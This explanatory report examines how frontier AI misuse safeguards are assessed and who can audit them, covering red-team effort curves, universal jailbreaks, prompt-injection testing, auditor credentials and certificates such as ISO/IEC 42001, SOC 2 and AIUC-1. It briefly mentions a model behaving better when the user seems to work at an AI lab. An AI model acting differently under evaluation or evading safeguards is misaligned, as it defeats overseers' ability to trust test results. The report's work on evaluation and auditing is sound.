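Developers sometimes cite a refusal rate to support claims about what a determined person could achieve with a model. Meta, for example, claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If each new attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and the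 developer may ban the user before the thirty-fifth. The refusal rate is still poor evidence for the developer's claim, because it counts individual messages and a determined person can send many.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do better. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts.

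Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, while the developer records how long each member spends getting round the safeguards. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Constant bans would make the results erratic, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to bans, which a separate team measures. The result is a curve showing how many requests an attacker can get answered for a given amount of effort.

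Clymer and colleagues then turn that curve into an estimate of harm. The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attempt that lasts for time t. In this model, safeguards affect only p(t). An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from an unprotected model. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them, estimated from the red team's results. Subtracting the damage expected in a world without the model gives the model's "uplift", the extra harm it causes.

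An invented example shows how much an estimate of the share of attackers that safeguards stop can depend on guesswork. Suppose an attacker needs 600 answers and makes ten requests a day, so getting them all takes 60 days without safeguards and 120 days with them. If half of all attackers would persist for 60 days but only a tenth for 120, the safeguards stop four out of five of those who would otherwise have got all the answers. If three in ten would persist for 120 days, the safeguards stop only two out of five. The red team's measurements are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about how long people who want to build biological weapons would persist has changed. There can't be much data on that.

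Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than no model. Expert assessment is the only evidence they list for four of the supporting claims in their safety case: that the AI model adds no serious risk by any other route, that the requests are representative, that the calculation errs on the side of caution, and that it sets an upper limit on how far the risk could rise over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly failed.

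Safeguards can also weaken after release. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps attacking its own model, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month of a warning. In one simulation, the risk crosses the acceptable limit three months after the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks any request. That figure depends on example settings, so an assessor would have to rerun the simulation with realistic ones. The assessor would then have to find out whether the company has ever fixed such a problem within a month.

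Different parts of this claim need different assessors. Biosecurity specialists should review the requests and grade the answers. Security testers should attack the safeguards, and machine-learning evaluators should check that the model and its filters behave in the test as they do for customers. Someone who studies terrorism or violent crime should examine the guesses about how many attackers there are and how long they persist. An auditor can check how quickly the company fixes faults and whether the red team's contracts reward success. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and to hold no shares in the company.

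### What each would miss alone

An accountant working alone could confirm that the red-team exercise took place, that the published results match the logs and that the right executive approved the release, even if the exercise tested for the wrong things. A certification auditor would look for a written testing procedure, trained staff and a schedule of reviews, and might find all three without learning whether the filters prevent misuse.

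A penetration tester would probably get past the safeguards but then struggle to judge whether the model's answers were useful. Three pages of confident but wrong microbiology would look like a successful attack. The study of novices found that outright refusals are often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt a determined user to look elsewhere. A tester who counts refusals could therefore rank two sets of safeguards in the wrong order.

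A biologist would recognise nonsense in a model's answers, but may conclude that the model is safe because it refuses plain questions, when a more practised attacker would have got answers within an hour. A machine-learning evaluator is less likely to make that mistake, but without a biologist's help might ask for textbook facts and overlook the practical advice that novices lack. The evaluator could also test the standard product thoroughly without learning that one large customer has a version with weaker filters, or that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends.

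Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. The assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from a part, though the finding about the part may be correct.

### Which providers can do which tasks?

The table rates how well each group of providers could do the ten tasks. An asterisk marks a rating based on some record of the group's work. The other ratings are judgements from what people in each trade normally do.

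| Task | Accountancy firms | Certification bodies | Security testers | Biosecurity specialists | Frontier evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a threat model | Little | Little | Some | Strong | Some |
| Designing a valid test | Little* | Little | Some | Some | Strong* |
| Elicitation | Little | Little | Some | Little | Strong |
| Attacking safeguards | Little | Little | Strong* | Little | Some |
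| Judging dangerous content | Little | Little | Strong for cyber | Strong for biology* | Some |
| Reading training and monitoring records | Some | Little | Some | Little | Strong |
| Interviewing staff | Strong | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
| Testing internal controls | Strong* | Some* | Some | Little | Little |
| Weighing evidence | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Writing a conclusion | Strong* | Some | Little | Little | Some* |

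Only eight of the 50 ratings have an asterisk, and most of those show that a group has done the work, not that it did it well. The accountants' three asterisks come from audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, recalls that the Big Four could handle questions about procedure and that practitioners understood the reporting rules. The field, not just the accountants, struggled with technical questions about how algorithms behave, largely because there were no criteria to judge them by. Brown's firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for the audits to follow accountants' standards, so he had a stake in their success.

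The rating for certification bodies reflects practitioners' complaints that ISO/IEC 42001 often checks whether a process exists rather than how well it works. Security testers have an asterisk because of Irregular's work for the labs, and biosecurity specialists have one because of SecureBio's tests. Frontier evaluators have two asterisks, one for experiments such as Transluce's and one for METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, though three of the paper's co-authors work at METR.

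### What practitioners say about skills

For *Going pro*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people who worked on outside audits, model evaluations, technical standards or the training and certification of assessors. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience managing risk. They doubted that one person could be expert in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a team of generalists.

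The interviewees wanted lawyers who could turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The ten tasks above involve little law because the White House accord sets no legal standard, but an auditor working under the Illinois Act will have to interpret a statute. Several interviewees thought that frontier systems may need different practices and experts than ordinary AI does. One said that methods for evaluating agents, which act with some independence, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If so, even an experienced evaluator can fall behind quickly.

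These are the opinions of 15 people with a professional interest in the field. The interviews show that experienced people have run into the same difficulty, but not whether a team with a lawyer finds more problems than one without, because the researchers did not watch audits or compare teams. Specialists must explain their work to one another, which is a skill in itself, and small firms may not be able to afford them all.

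Cari Miller, who heads AI governance at the US Center for Inclusive Change, told English accountants much the same at a May 2025 conference described in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025). She divided the work into governance (an organisation's oversight of AI), the system's performance and its design. Performance needs a data scientist, she said, but an organisational psychologist might be better at governance. She called AI assurance a "team sport" and said there was no university course for it. This fits the finding by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute that training in each neighbouring field covers only part of an AI auditor's job.

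Gareth James of EY told the conference that people who assure AI should at least have used such systems and helped to build them. EY lets its staff try AI on the firm's own systems before offering it to clients. That seems like good preparation for assessing a company's customer-service agent, but it is less useful for assessing a frontier model, because building a tool on someone else's model teaches little about how a lab trains one.

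Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team is a useful warning, because a team without a data engineer should not sign off on the training data. But it is too strict as a requirement. A financial auditor can check a bank's loans without being able to run the bank, and a biologist can judge a model's answer without knowing how to train the model. An audit team that follows the rule will also share the developer's gaps. If nobody at the lab understands how teenagers talk about self-harm, an audit team with the same roles won't either.

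### Accountants or technical evaluators?

The accountants argue that outsiders can rely on a finding only if they know how the assessor reached it and whom the assessor answers to. Brown argues that the accounting profession has worked on these problems for decades, and that AI assessors keep trying to solve them from scratch. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, requires the practitioner to be independent, competent and sceptical, and to gather enough suitable evidence. Related rules cover quality control across the firm.

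The standard also requires precision. The criteria for an engagement must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor could therefore give an opinion on whether a red team of stated skill, working for a stated time, got fewer than a stated number of requests answered, but not on whether a model's safeguards are "strong". The reader also learns how much confidence to place in the opinion. "Reasonable assurance" comes with a positive conclusion, while "limited assurance" means only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a material error.

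Accountants accused of not understanding the technology can reply that they can draw on the expertise of others. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, licensing rules require them to have the necessary expertise on their teams, and they can work alongside IT specialists. The journal belongs to the accountants' professional body, which would like its members to have this work. Accountants also have an argument against leaving it to technical people. *Five key lessons for auditing AI*, from IQT, the investment firm that backs technology for American intelligence agencies, warns that many data scientists are biased in favour of AI models, and that an audit team made up entirely of them may share the same blind spots.

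Technical evaluators reply that an assessor can follow a procedure flawlessly and still give a confident opinion based on a worthless test. Independence does not help an assessor who cannot tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacks a capability or because the testers failed to elicit it. Scepticism helps little unless the assessor knows what to question. An accountant can demand evidence that the safeguards work and then accept a 98% refusal rate because it looks precise and the logs support it, without being able to judge whether the test was any good.

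Requiring criteria also has a drawback. An evaluator's most important finding may be something nobody thought to write a criterion for, such as a model behaving better when the user seems to work at an AI lab, and an engagement with fixed criteria might have no place for it. The EU code partly supports the evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as requiring outside evaluators to have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional. Evaluators also want to do more than test models. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* also covers audits of deployment, security and governance, and argues that overlapping audits are more likely to catch risks before they cause harm.

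Accountants are right to worry that readers have no reason to trust evaluators' reports, and evaluators are right to worry that readers will trust accountants' reports that are wrong. Accountants could do a large share of the work on the accord's narrow question, which is whether a company's controls operate as the company intends. They could not determine whether safeguards would stop a novice who wanted to make a biological weapon.

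Teaching evaluators to audit would probably be quicker than teaching auditors to evaluate models. Brown describes assurance skills as well understood and teachable, and says nobody has yet worked out how to combine them with technical expertise. A course can teach an evaluator to plan an engagement and document evidence, but it doesn't provide a licence that the evaluator could lose or a department that inspects colleagues' work. A non-profit with 35 staff would find it hard to build such a department.

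### One lead auditor, several specialists

Most people in this debate recommend mixed teams. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the scope, the assessments, the conclusions and the report, whichever organisations the specialists come from. A small team from a single organisation might manage an AAL-1 audit, which takes weeks or a few months and relies heavily on what the company says. An AAL-2 audit, in which auditors spend months reproducing the company's tests and checking how it makes decisions, is more likely to involve subcontractors.

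Money limits the size of such a team. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The upper figure would pay one evaluator at METR's highest advertised salary for a little over a year. A team that matched a lab role for role would cost far more.

Mixed teams also have problems that a single assessor does not. There is a danger that nobody feels responsible, though a lead auditor should reduce it. Standards of work may vary, and every extra organisation brings its own possible conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also worry about gaps between separate contracts. If a company hires penetration testers to examine its network and evaluators to examine its model, the lead auditor needs to see both sets of findings, because someone who can steal the model does not need to defeat its safeguards.

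Findings can change as they pass from one person to the next. In the biological example, the biologist might score an answer at 0.4 and add that it would save a novice time but contains a serious mistake that a novice might not notice. The evaluator would enter 0.4 into the curve, and the lead auditor might write that the model gives "limited help". That wording leaves out the biologist's warning about the mistake. The biologist should therefore read the final wording before anyone signs it.

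Secrecy makes an assessment team's work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues note that biological test questions and answer keys can contain information that should not circulate widely. The lead auditor may then have to take responsibility for work that only part of the team can see. If the team can find a second biologist with access, that person could check the work.

A lead auditor may also lend a respected name to a report that a subcontractor really wrote. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, which research has found to improve results in financial auditing. A signature would probably help most if the signer understood the technical argument well enough to reject it. An accountant with several years of frontier work could lead such a team, as could an evaluator who has learned to audit, but there are probably few of either.

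### How much of the work could AI do?

AI tools could take over some of these tasks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can and to monitor models continuously for changes in behaviour. They also suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for a company to share directly. Automation suits work that someone can check afterwards, such as rerunning a test or searching a year of logs for missing approvals.

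There seems to be no published trial from 2026 in which AI agents carried out a frontier audit. Language models have helped novices reach expert level on computer-based biology tasks, which suggests that a model might help an evaluator who knows little biology draft better questions. But an evaluator who needs that help may not notice when the model is wrong.

An AI judge is also not fully independent if the lab under assessment built it, because the lab is then helping to audit itself. A rival's model avoids that problem, but it may have the same weaknesses as the model under assessment if both developers used similar data and methods. Auditors could measure the effect of these weaknesses by having human experts grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the AI's scores. The team would still need biologists, though they would have fewer answers to read.

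## What do certificates for auditors, companies and AI products prove?

Buyers who cannot examine an AI system usually cannot judge its assessors either, so they look for certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 certification to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. An auditor who uses its agents may also have a personal credential in AI auditing. These can all be genuine and still not answer a customer's main question, because each covers something different. The personal credential covers what the auditor knew on the day of an exam, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company runs its AI work, SOC 2 covers how it protects its systems and data, and AIUC-1 covers how its agents behaved in a set of tests.

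### Credentials for people

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. It is the easiest of the main four to enter because candidates need no earlier qualification. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, and candidates should study for at least 30 hours, according to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026). One sample question requires candidates to know that a system is explainable when people can understand its input, output and functioning, and another asks which measures a company should track after it deploys a model. Someone who writes AI policy ought to know these things, but a candidate could answer every question correctly without ever having tested a model.

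ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025. Candidates must either hold ISACA's older CISA certificate or work in IT audit or advice and hold one of several listed accountancy or internal-audit qualifications, according to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*. The rule makes sense for an exam that adds AI to existing audit skills, but it would presumably exclude most of the researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier AI models. The syllabus in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 46% of the exam to AI operations, where testing is one of seven topics. If ISACA weights the seven equally, about six of the 90 questions concern how to test an AI system.

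BABL AI, an algorithm-auditing firm, requires more work from its candidates. For full certification, they need a degree and basic mathematics, and they take five courses of about 30 hours each, according to BABL AI's *Are you ready for the AI-powered future?*. They then complete a project and sit an exam on case studies. One sample case in its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) concerns a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with job descriptions. The statistics course covers adversarial testing and the difference between internal and external validity in enough depth for a non-technical auditor to talk to a specialist. BABL AI is also unusually frank that its training does not prepare anyone to audit without supervision by a more experienced auditor.

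ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, certifies auditors in one law or scheme at a time. Its EU AI Act course covers all its criteria for the Act, and other courses cover the Digital Services Act and New York City's rules on hiring tools. Two auditors with the same training should look for the same things, but they have learned ForHumanity's reading of a law, and a regulator may read the law differently. ForHumanity calls conformity with its criteria the highest available form of compliance with the AI Act, though it also says it will apply for EU approval of those criteria in the future.

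| Credential | Who can get it | Exam | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions | Every two years, with 20 credits of further education |
| AAIA | Holders of CISA or a listed accountancy or audit qualification | 90 questions | Every three years, with 10 hours of AI training a year |
| BABL AI certification | Graduates who pass five courses and a project | About 40 questions, some with short written answers | Every year, by refresher exam, further education or both |
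| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | People who have taken its foundations course | A series of exams on set criteria | Continuing education |

The exams are fairly cheap. The AIGP costs $799, or $649 for members, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a training vendor, puts the typical total, including study materials, at $900 to $3,500. The AAIA exam costs $599, or $459 for members, according to Training Camp's *What is AAIA*, and ISACA adds a $50 application fee. The number of people who hold each credential is harder to find, because the issuers' exam pages don't list totals.

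Holders can keep most of these credentials for a long time after passing one exam. According to *Certification*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, an American database of occupations, ISACA requires continuing education but no second exam. IAPP has similar rules. AI changes so quickly that a three-year-old pass shows little about what the holder knows now. BABL AI has a better idea, a yearly refresher, although it lets some holders renew through further education instead.

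None of the four published outlines mentions elicitation, biological misuse or models that deceive their developers, though ISACA lists threats specific to AI and BABL AI teaches adversarial testing. Someone could hold all four credentials and not know whether a low score on a biology test meant that the model was safe or that the test was badly run. These omissions aren't a fault in exams for people who check hiring tools and customer-service agents. They would matter a great deal if a lab cited such a credential as proof that its auditor could judge frontier risks, and nothing in the White House accord would stop a lab from doing so.

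Even for ordinary AI, the value of the credentials is unclear. In September 2025 the UK government found that the quality of existing AI assurance certifications was hard to determine, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, had accredited none of the organisations issuing them. In America, the AIGP lacks the accreditation that some of IAPP's privacy credentials have, according to IAPP's *Candidate Handbook*. An unaccredited exam may still be good. Better evidence would come from testing certified and uncertified auditors on the same system with planted faults, but no issuer appears to have published such a comparison.

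The UK government wants to build an AI assurance profession. It plans a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, which could later support a certification or registration scheme, perhaps starting with auditors. It saw the Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for that field in Britain, as a possible model. It thought an immediate move to a regulated body might be premature, which seems right while practitioners still disagree about what an AI assessor needs to know.

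### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose the company with the homework chatbot wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system, which consists of the policies, people and records behind its AI work. It first decides which products and activities the system will cover. It then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, lists what could go wrong and rates each item. It must also consider how the chatbot might affect its users and society.

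Next the company chooses controls to deal with those risks. It compares them with the 38 in an annex to the standard and explains in writing why it has left any out. For example, it might require a safety test before every update and name a manager who must approve the result. Before the certifier arrives, the company audits itself, and its executives review how well the system is working.

The certifier's audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They later return to interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents require. The company must fix any serious gap they find before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and do a fuller one before renewal.

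Accredited certificates are recent. The American accreditation body approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. A year later, the British accreditation body, UKAS, had nearly finished accrediting its first group of seven, which included BSI and Schellman.

The frontier developer Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman. Two months earlier, Amazon's cloud business had announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other companies. That certificate did not cover any other Amazon services, even similar ones. Companies widen the scope of their certificates as they add products, so a buyer needs the scope statement on the current certificate, not the press release about the first one.

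### How a certified lab could release a dangerous model

A hypothetical frontier lab limits the scope of its certification to the models it sells. Its staff rate biological misuse as unlikely because the last model gave little help with it. They choose a control that looks sensible, in which a team tests the model's knowledge of biology before each release and a vice-president approves the result. The certifier samples six releases, finds a test report and an approval for each, and issues the certificate.

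In March the lab finishes a much more capable model. The team spends one afternoon testing it on 200 textbook questions, without a biologist present or any attempt to draw out its full ability. The model scores about as well as its predecessor, so the vice-president approves the release. Within weeks someone finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, and the model guides a novice through work that used to need an expert. When the certifier returns in October, it samples the March release and finds a test report and an approval. The lab keeps its certificate without having lied to anyone.

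A good auditor might have caught the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to use competent staff and to check whether its controls work, so an auditor who knew enough could have asked why there was no biologist on the team. But the standard lets the lab decide how hard the test must be and what result should stop a release. An auditor who thinks the lab's limit is reckless can record a fault only if the lab has broken the standard or its own rules.

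A certificate's scope could also leave out dangerous models that are not yet on sale. The Hugging Face intrusion of summer 2026 came from models that OpenAI was still testing, which a certificate limited to products on sale would not have covered. A lab might have innocent reasons for that limit, such as the extra cost of auditing its research teams.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 results in an accountant's report, not a certificate, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security. Management can choose to include controls over availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which roughly means that the system handles data completely and correctly. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve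 months.

A Type 2 report includes the accountant's tests and any failures they found. A customer might learn, for example, that two out of 25 former employees could still log in a month after they left. An ISO certificate gives no such detail, and a SOC 3 report, a short version for general use, leaves out much of it. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that most assessors produce something like a summary SOC 3 when they present the results of AI evaluations to customers. She also described a "scope negotiation" before the work starts, in which the vendor has to decide which AI risks it wants to address. The accountant may therefore never examine a risk that the vendor hasn't thought of.

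The AICPA did not design SOC 2 for AI agents, so a SOC 2 report on the homework chatbot could show that only authorised staff can change its instructions, but not how it answers teenagers. The AICPA proposed an update to the criteria in October 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Reports that accountants issue this winter will therefore still use the current criteria.

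### AIUC-1 and tests of AI agents

AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to address what agents do. The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies apply it. One certified vendor may therefore have implemented twice as many controls as another.

According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the vendor chooses the agent and the auditor. Once a year, the auditor collects evidence on the vendor's controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, including tests for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the agent reads), then issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter.

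The quarterly tests are the best part of the scheme. Suppose a travel company's agent passes on 1 March, and on 10 March the company lets it issue refunds. If testing were annual, outsiders might not try to trick the agent into a false refund until the following spring. With quarterly tests, AIUC should try this by June, if refunds fall within the vendor's scope. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the most recent quarterly results.

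Zeltser's main worry about scope is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data and uses the assessment covers. A bank buying an agent that moves money might rely on a certificate for a version that only drafted emails. He also warns that vendors can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone. Those domains are probably the parts of AIUC-1 closest to frontier risks, and a written policy is weak evidence about either.

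AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. By contrast, ISO does not certify anyone against ISO/IEC 42001, and the AICPA does not carry out SOC 2 examinations. AIUC's founders argue that they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This does give them an incentive to test properly that most certifiers lack, but only for losses that the insurance covers. If the homework chatbot harmed a teenager, the insurer might owe a large sum or nothing, depending on the contract.

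The AICPA has lent the scheme some of its own standing through a joint package of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations launched it in October 2026 as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The two parts complement each other, because an accountant can check who is able to alter an agent and testers can check what it does when a customer lies to it. But "comprehensive" is too strong, because the package doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001, and Zeltser thinks a buyer needs evidence on both the agent and the management system around it. It also doesn't establish whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon, which the public needs to know even if a travel company's customers don't.

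So few companies are involved that they often deal with one another. Fieldguide's agents have AIUC-1 certification, and its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies. Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC approved, and in Fieldguide's press release, Schellman's chief executive praised the rigour of the testing. BSI, the British certifier, now also audits operating controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

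### Measuring bias in the same way

BSI separately sells algorithm and dataset testing, which is closer to laboratory work. Its testers measure bias using ISO/IEC 24027, so another team could repeat the measurement. The result may no longer hold once the owner retrains the model.

A shared method makes results comparable, but someone still has to choose what to measure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool shortlists the 50 men and 30 women who are qualified. If the tester compares the share of all applicants shortlisted from each group, the tool looks biased, because the women's rate is only 60% of the men's. If the tester counts only qualified applicants, the tool looks fair, because the rate is 100% for both groups. Both calculations are correct, so a client who wanted a good result could ask for the second, and a customer who saw only the words "tested for bias" would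 not know about the first.

The UK government suggested that future certification against this standard could show that an assessor's methods are consistent and repeatable. That would be useful to buyers, but they would still have to ask which measure the assessor used and why.

### Are certificates worth having?

Certificates save vendors and their customers a lot of work. If a vendor has 300 business customers and each sends its own questionnaire about security and AI, the vendor's staff spend weeks filling in forms, and the small customers don't know how to interpret the answers. One outside assessment can replace much of that work. A school with no technical staff can then rely on the same check as a bank. The cost per customer also falls, since the vendor spreads the price of one audit across all of them.

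Certificates also set a minimum standard. A company that has nobody responsible for AI risk, keeps no record of incidents and releases updates without testing them would struggle to pass a competent ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An engineer who wants to delay an untested update has a stronger argument if the company could lose its certificate. The records that a certifier requires can also help other assessors later. In the example of the frontier lab, an outside evaluator who read the March test report would see that the test consisted only of 200 textbook questions.

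Certificates are less useful for telling a good vendor from an adequate one, since both pass. Once most sellers of hiring tools have a certificate, buyers have reason to ask why the few others lack one, but the certificate no longer helps them choose among the sellers that have it.

The UK government's doubts about certifying the methods that assessors use also apply to certifying AI products. Certification can be slow and expensive, which favours large firms. The government cites a 2021 survey which found that certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year. Developers now replace their models faster than that, so customers would often have stopped using a model by the time it was certified. The government also saw a danger of "inferring consensus where it does not exist". It cites a World Privacy Forum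 report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. If a standard adopted one of those measures, auditors would mark down companies that didn't use it, and every certified company would make the same mistake.

A current certificate with the right scope is useful to a business choosing a customer-service agent, but recent test results are more useful. A certificate for a lab's management system adds very little evidence about whether its frontier model is dangerous.

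### When the evidence behind a report is weak

A certificate or report proves less if the assessor did not do the work properly, and buyers can rarely tell. The AICPA, an accountants' body, says in an undated notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. The notice does not name the vendor or report any finding, and the allegations may be wrong. The AICPA says it would act against any members who had failed to follow professional standards, and that it refers unlicensed practitioners to state regulators.

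The notice also directs accountants to ethics guidance on business arrangements with companies that sell SOC 2 tools. These companies' software collects evidence of a client's controls, which can save an auditor days of work. But the software could also supply a template policy and mark the control as complete, the client might accept the template without reading it, and a hurried accountant might accept the mark without checking. The resulting report would look much like one from an accountant who had checked. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

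This is a warning about compliance reports in general. There seems to be no publicly known, proven case of a faulty ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate. That is weak evidence that the certificates are reliable, because the oldest are only about two years old and auditors keep their working papers private. A bad certificate may go unnoticed until the company that holds it has a serious accident.

Buyers can protect themselves a little by asking for the full SOC 2 report instead of the badge and checking whether the firm that signed it has a licence. They can also read the report's list of failures. If a 15-person start-up had none in a whole year, it is worth asking the accountant how many records they looked at.

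## Who checks the auditors?

An accountant who signs a worthless SOC 2 report can lose their licence, but most other AI assessors are not licensed. Certification bodies are subject to oversight, and several governments want similar oversight for auditors and evaluators, but most of the rules are unfinished and some will not apply until 2029.

### The chain above a certificate

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, checks certifiers such as BSI, which might certify the company with the homework chatbot. Its assessors examine how a certifier works and watch its auditors audit a real client. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in Britain, America, China and India. The main American equivalent is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). No higher body oversees the national ones, which inspect one another under international agreements.

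Certifiers do not need accreditation, so an unaccredited firm can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate that looks much like an accredited firm's. British buyers can look for accredited certifiers in CertCheck, an online UKAS service.

UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system, such as those for food safety or energy use. In July 2025, ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The most important concern auditors' competence and the time allotted to audits.

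The certifier must make sure that the people who plan an audit, carry it out and decide on the certificate understand how AI systems work, the risks they create and the law that applies. One auditor does not have to know all of this, as long as the team does. A team that has only audited passwords and backups, for example, should not audit the homework chatbot. There is no common exam, so each certifier decides how to test its own staff, and the accreditation body judges whether its method is good enough.

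Audit time matters because certifiers compete on price. Suppose one offers to audit the chatbot company in eight days and another in three. The company would get the same certificate from either, so it has little reason to pay for the longer audit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to calculate the time they need, based largely on how many people do the work the certificate covers and adjusted for factors such as the complexity of the AI systems. An accreditation body can then challenge the three-day offer. Still, headcount is a poor guide to risk, since a company with 50 employees can run a chatbot for ten million teenagers.

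In September 2025, UKAS was accrediting its first seven certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. All seven were established certification businesses, such as Intertek and LRQA, and none was a frontier evaluator. Another 12 certifiers had applications in progress, so Britain has 19 if they have all succeeded since. ANAB has also approved others since its first. A reliable current total for Britain or the United States is hard to find, and adding the two would count some firms twice, because an international certifier can hold accreditation in several countries. Schellman, for example, is American but was among the seven in Britain.

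UKAS was also still inviting technical experts to help it judge certifiers, so the shortage of skilled people extends to the accreditation body itself. An accreditation assessor who knows little about AI can confirm that a certifier follows its own training policy without noticing that the training is bad.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to join a register, which they can do without passing a test. SB 813 creates an optional status that auditors must qualify for. The Transparency Coalition describes the pair as creating industry standards and a licensing process, which is roughly right, although neither law requires auditors to show that they are qualified.

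California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and any certifications it holds, though it need not hold any. It also files a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

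Once registered, an auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the skills it needs, including specialist expertise, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. It may not assess its own work or assign anyone who had an important role in the same subject matter at the client during the previous 12 months. The auditor must list in its report what it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access or evidence, and must keep its documentation for ten years.

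Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version would have banned this for a year after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so a lab can offer the lead auditor a job the day after it receives the report.

Under the law, accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting its requirements on independence, reporting and specialist expertise. Their ethics code does require competence, but the California Board of Accountancy, not the AI agency, would investigate a complaint that an accountancy firm had sent people who couldn't judge whether a biology test was any good.

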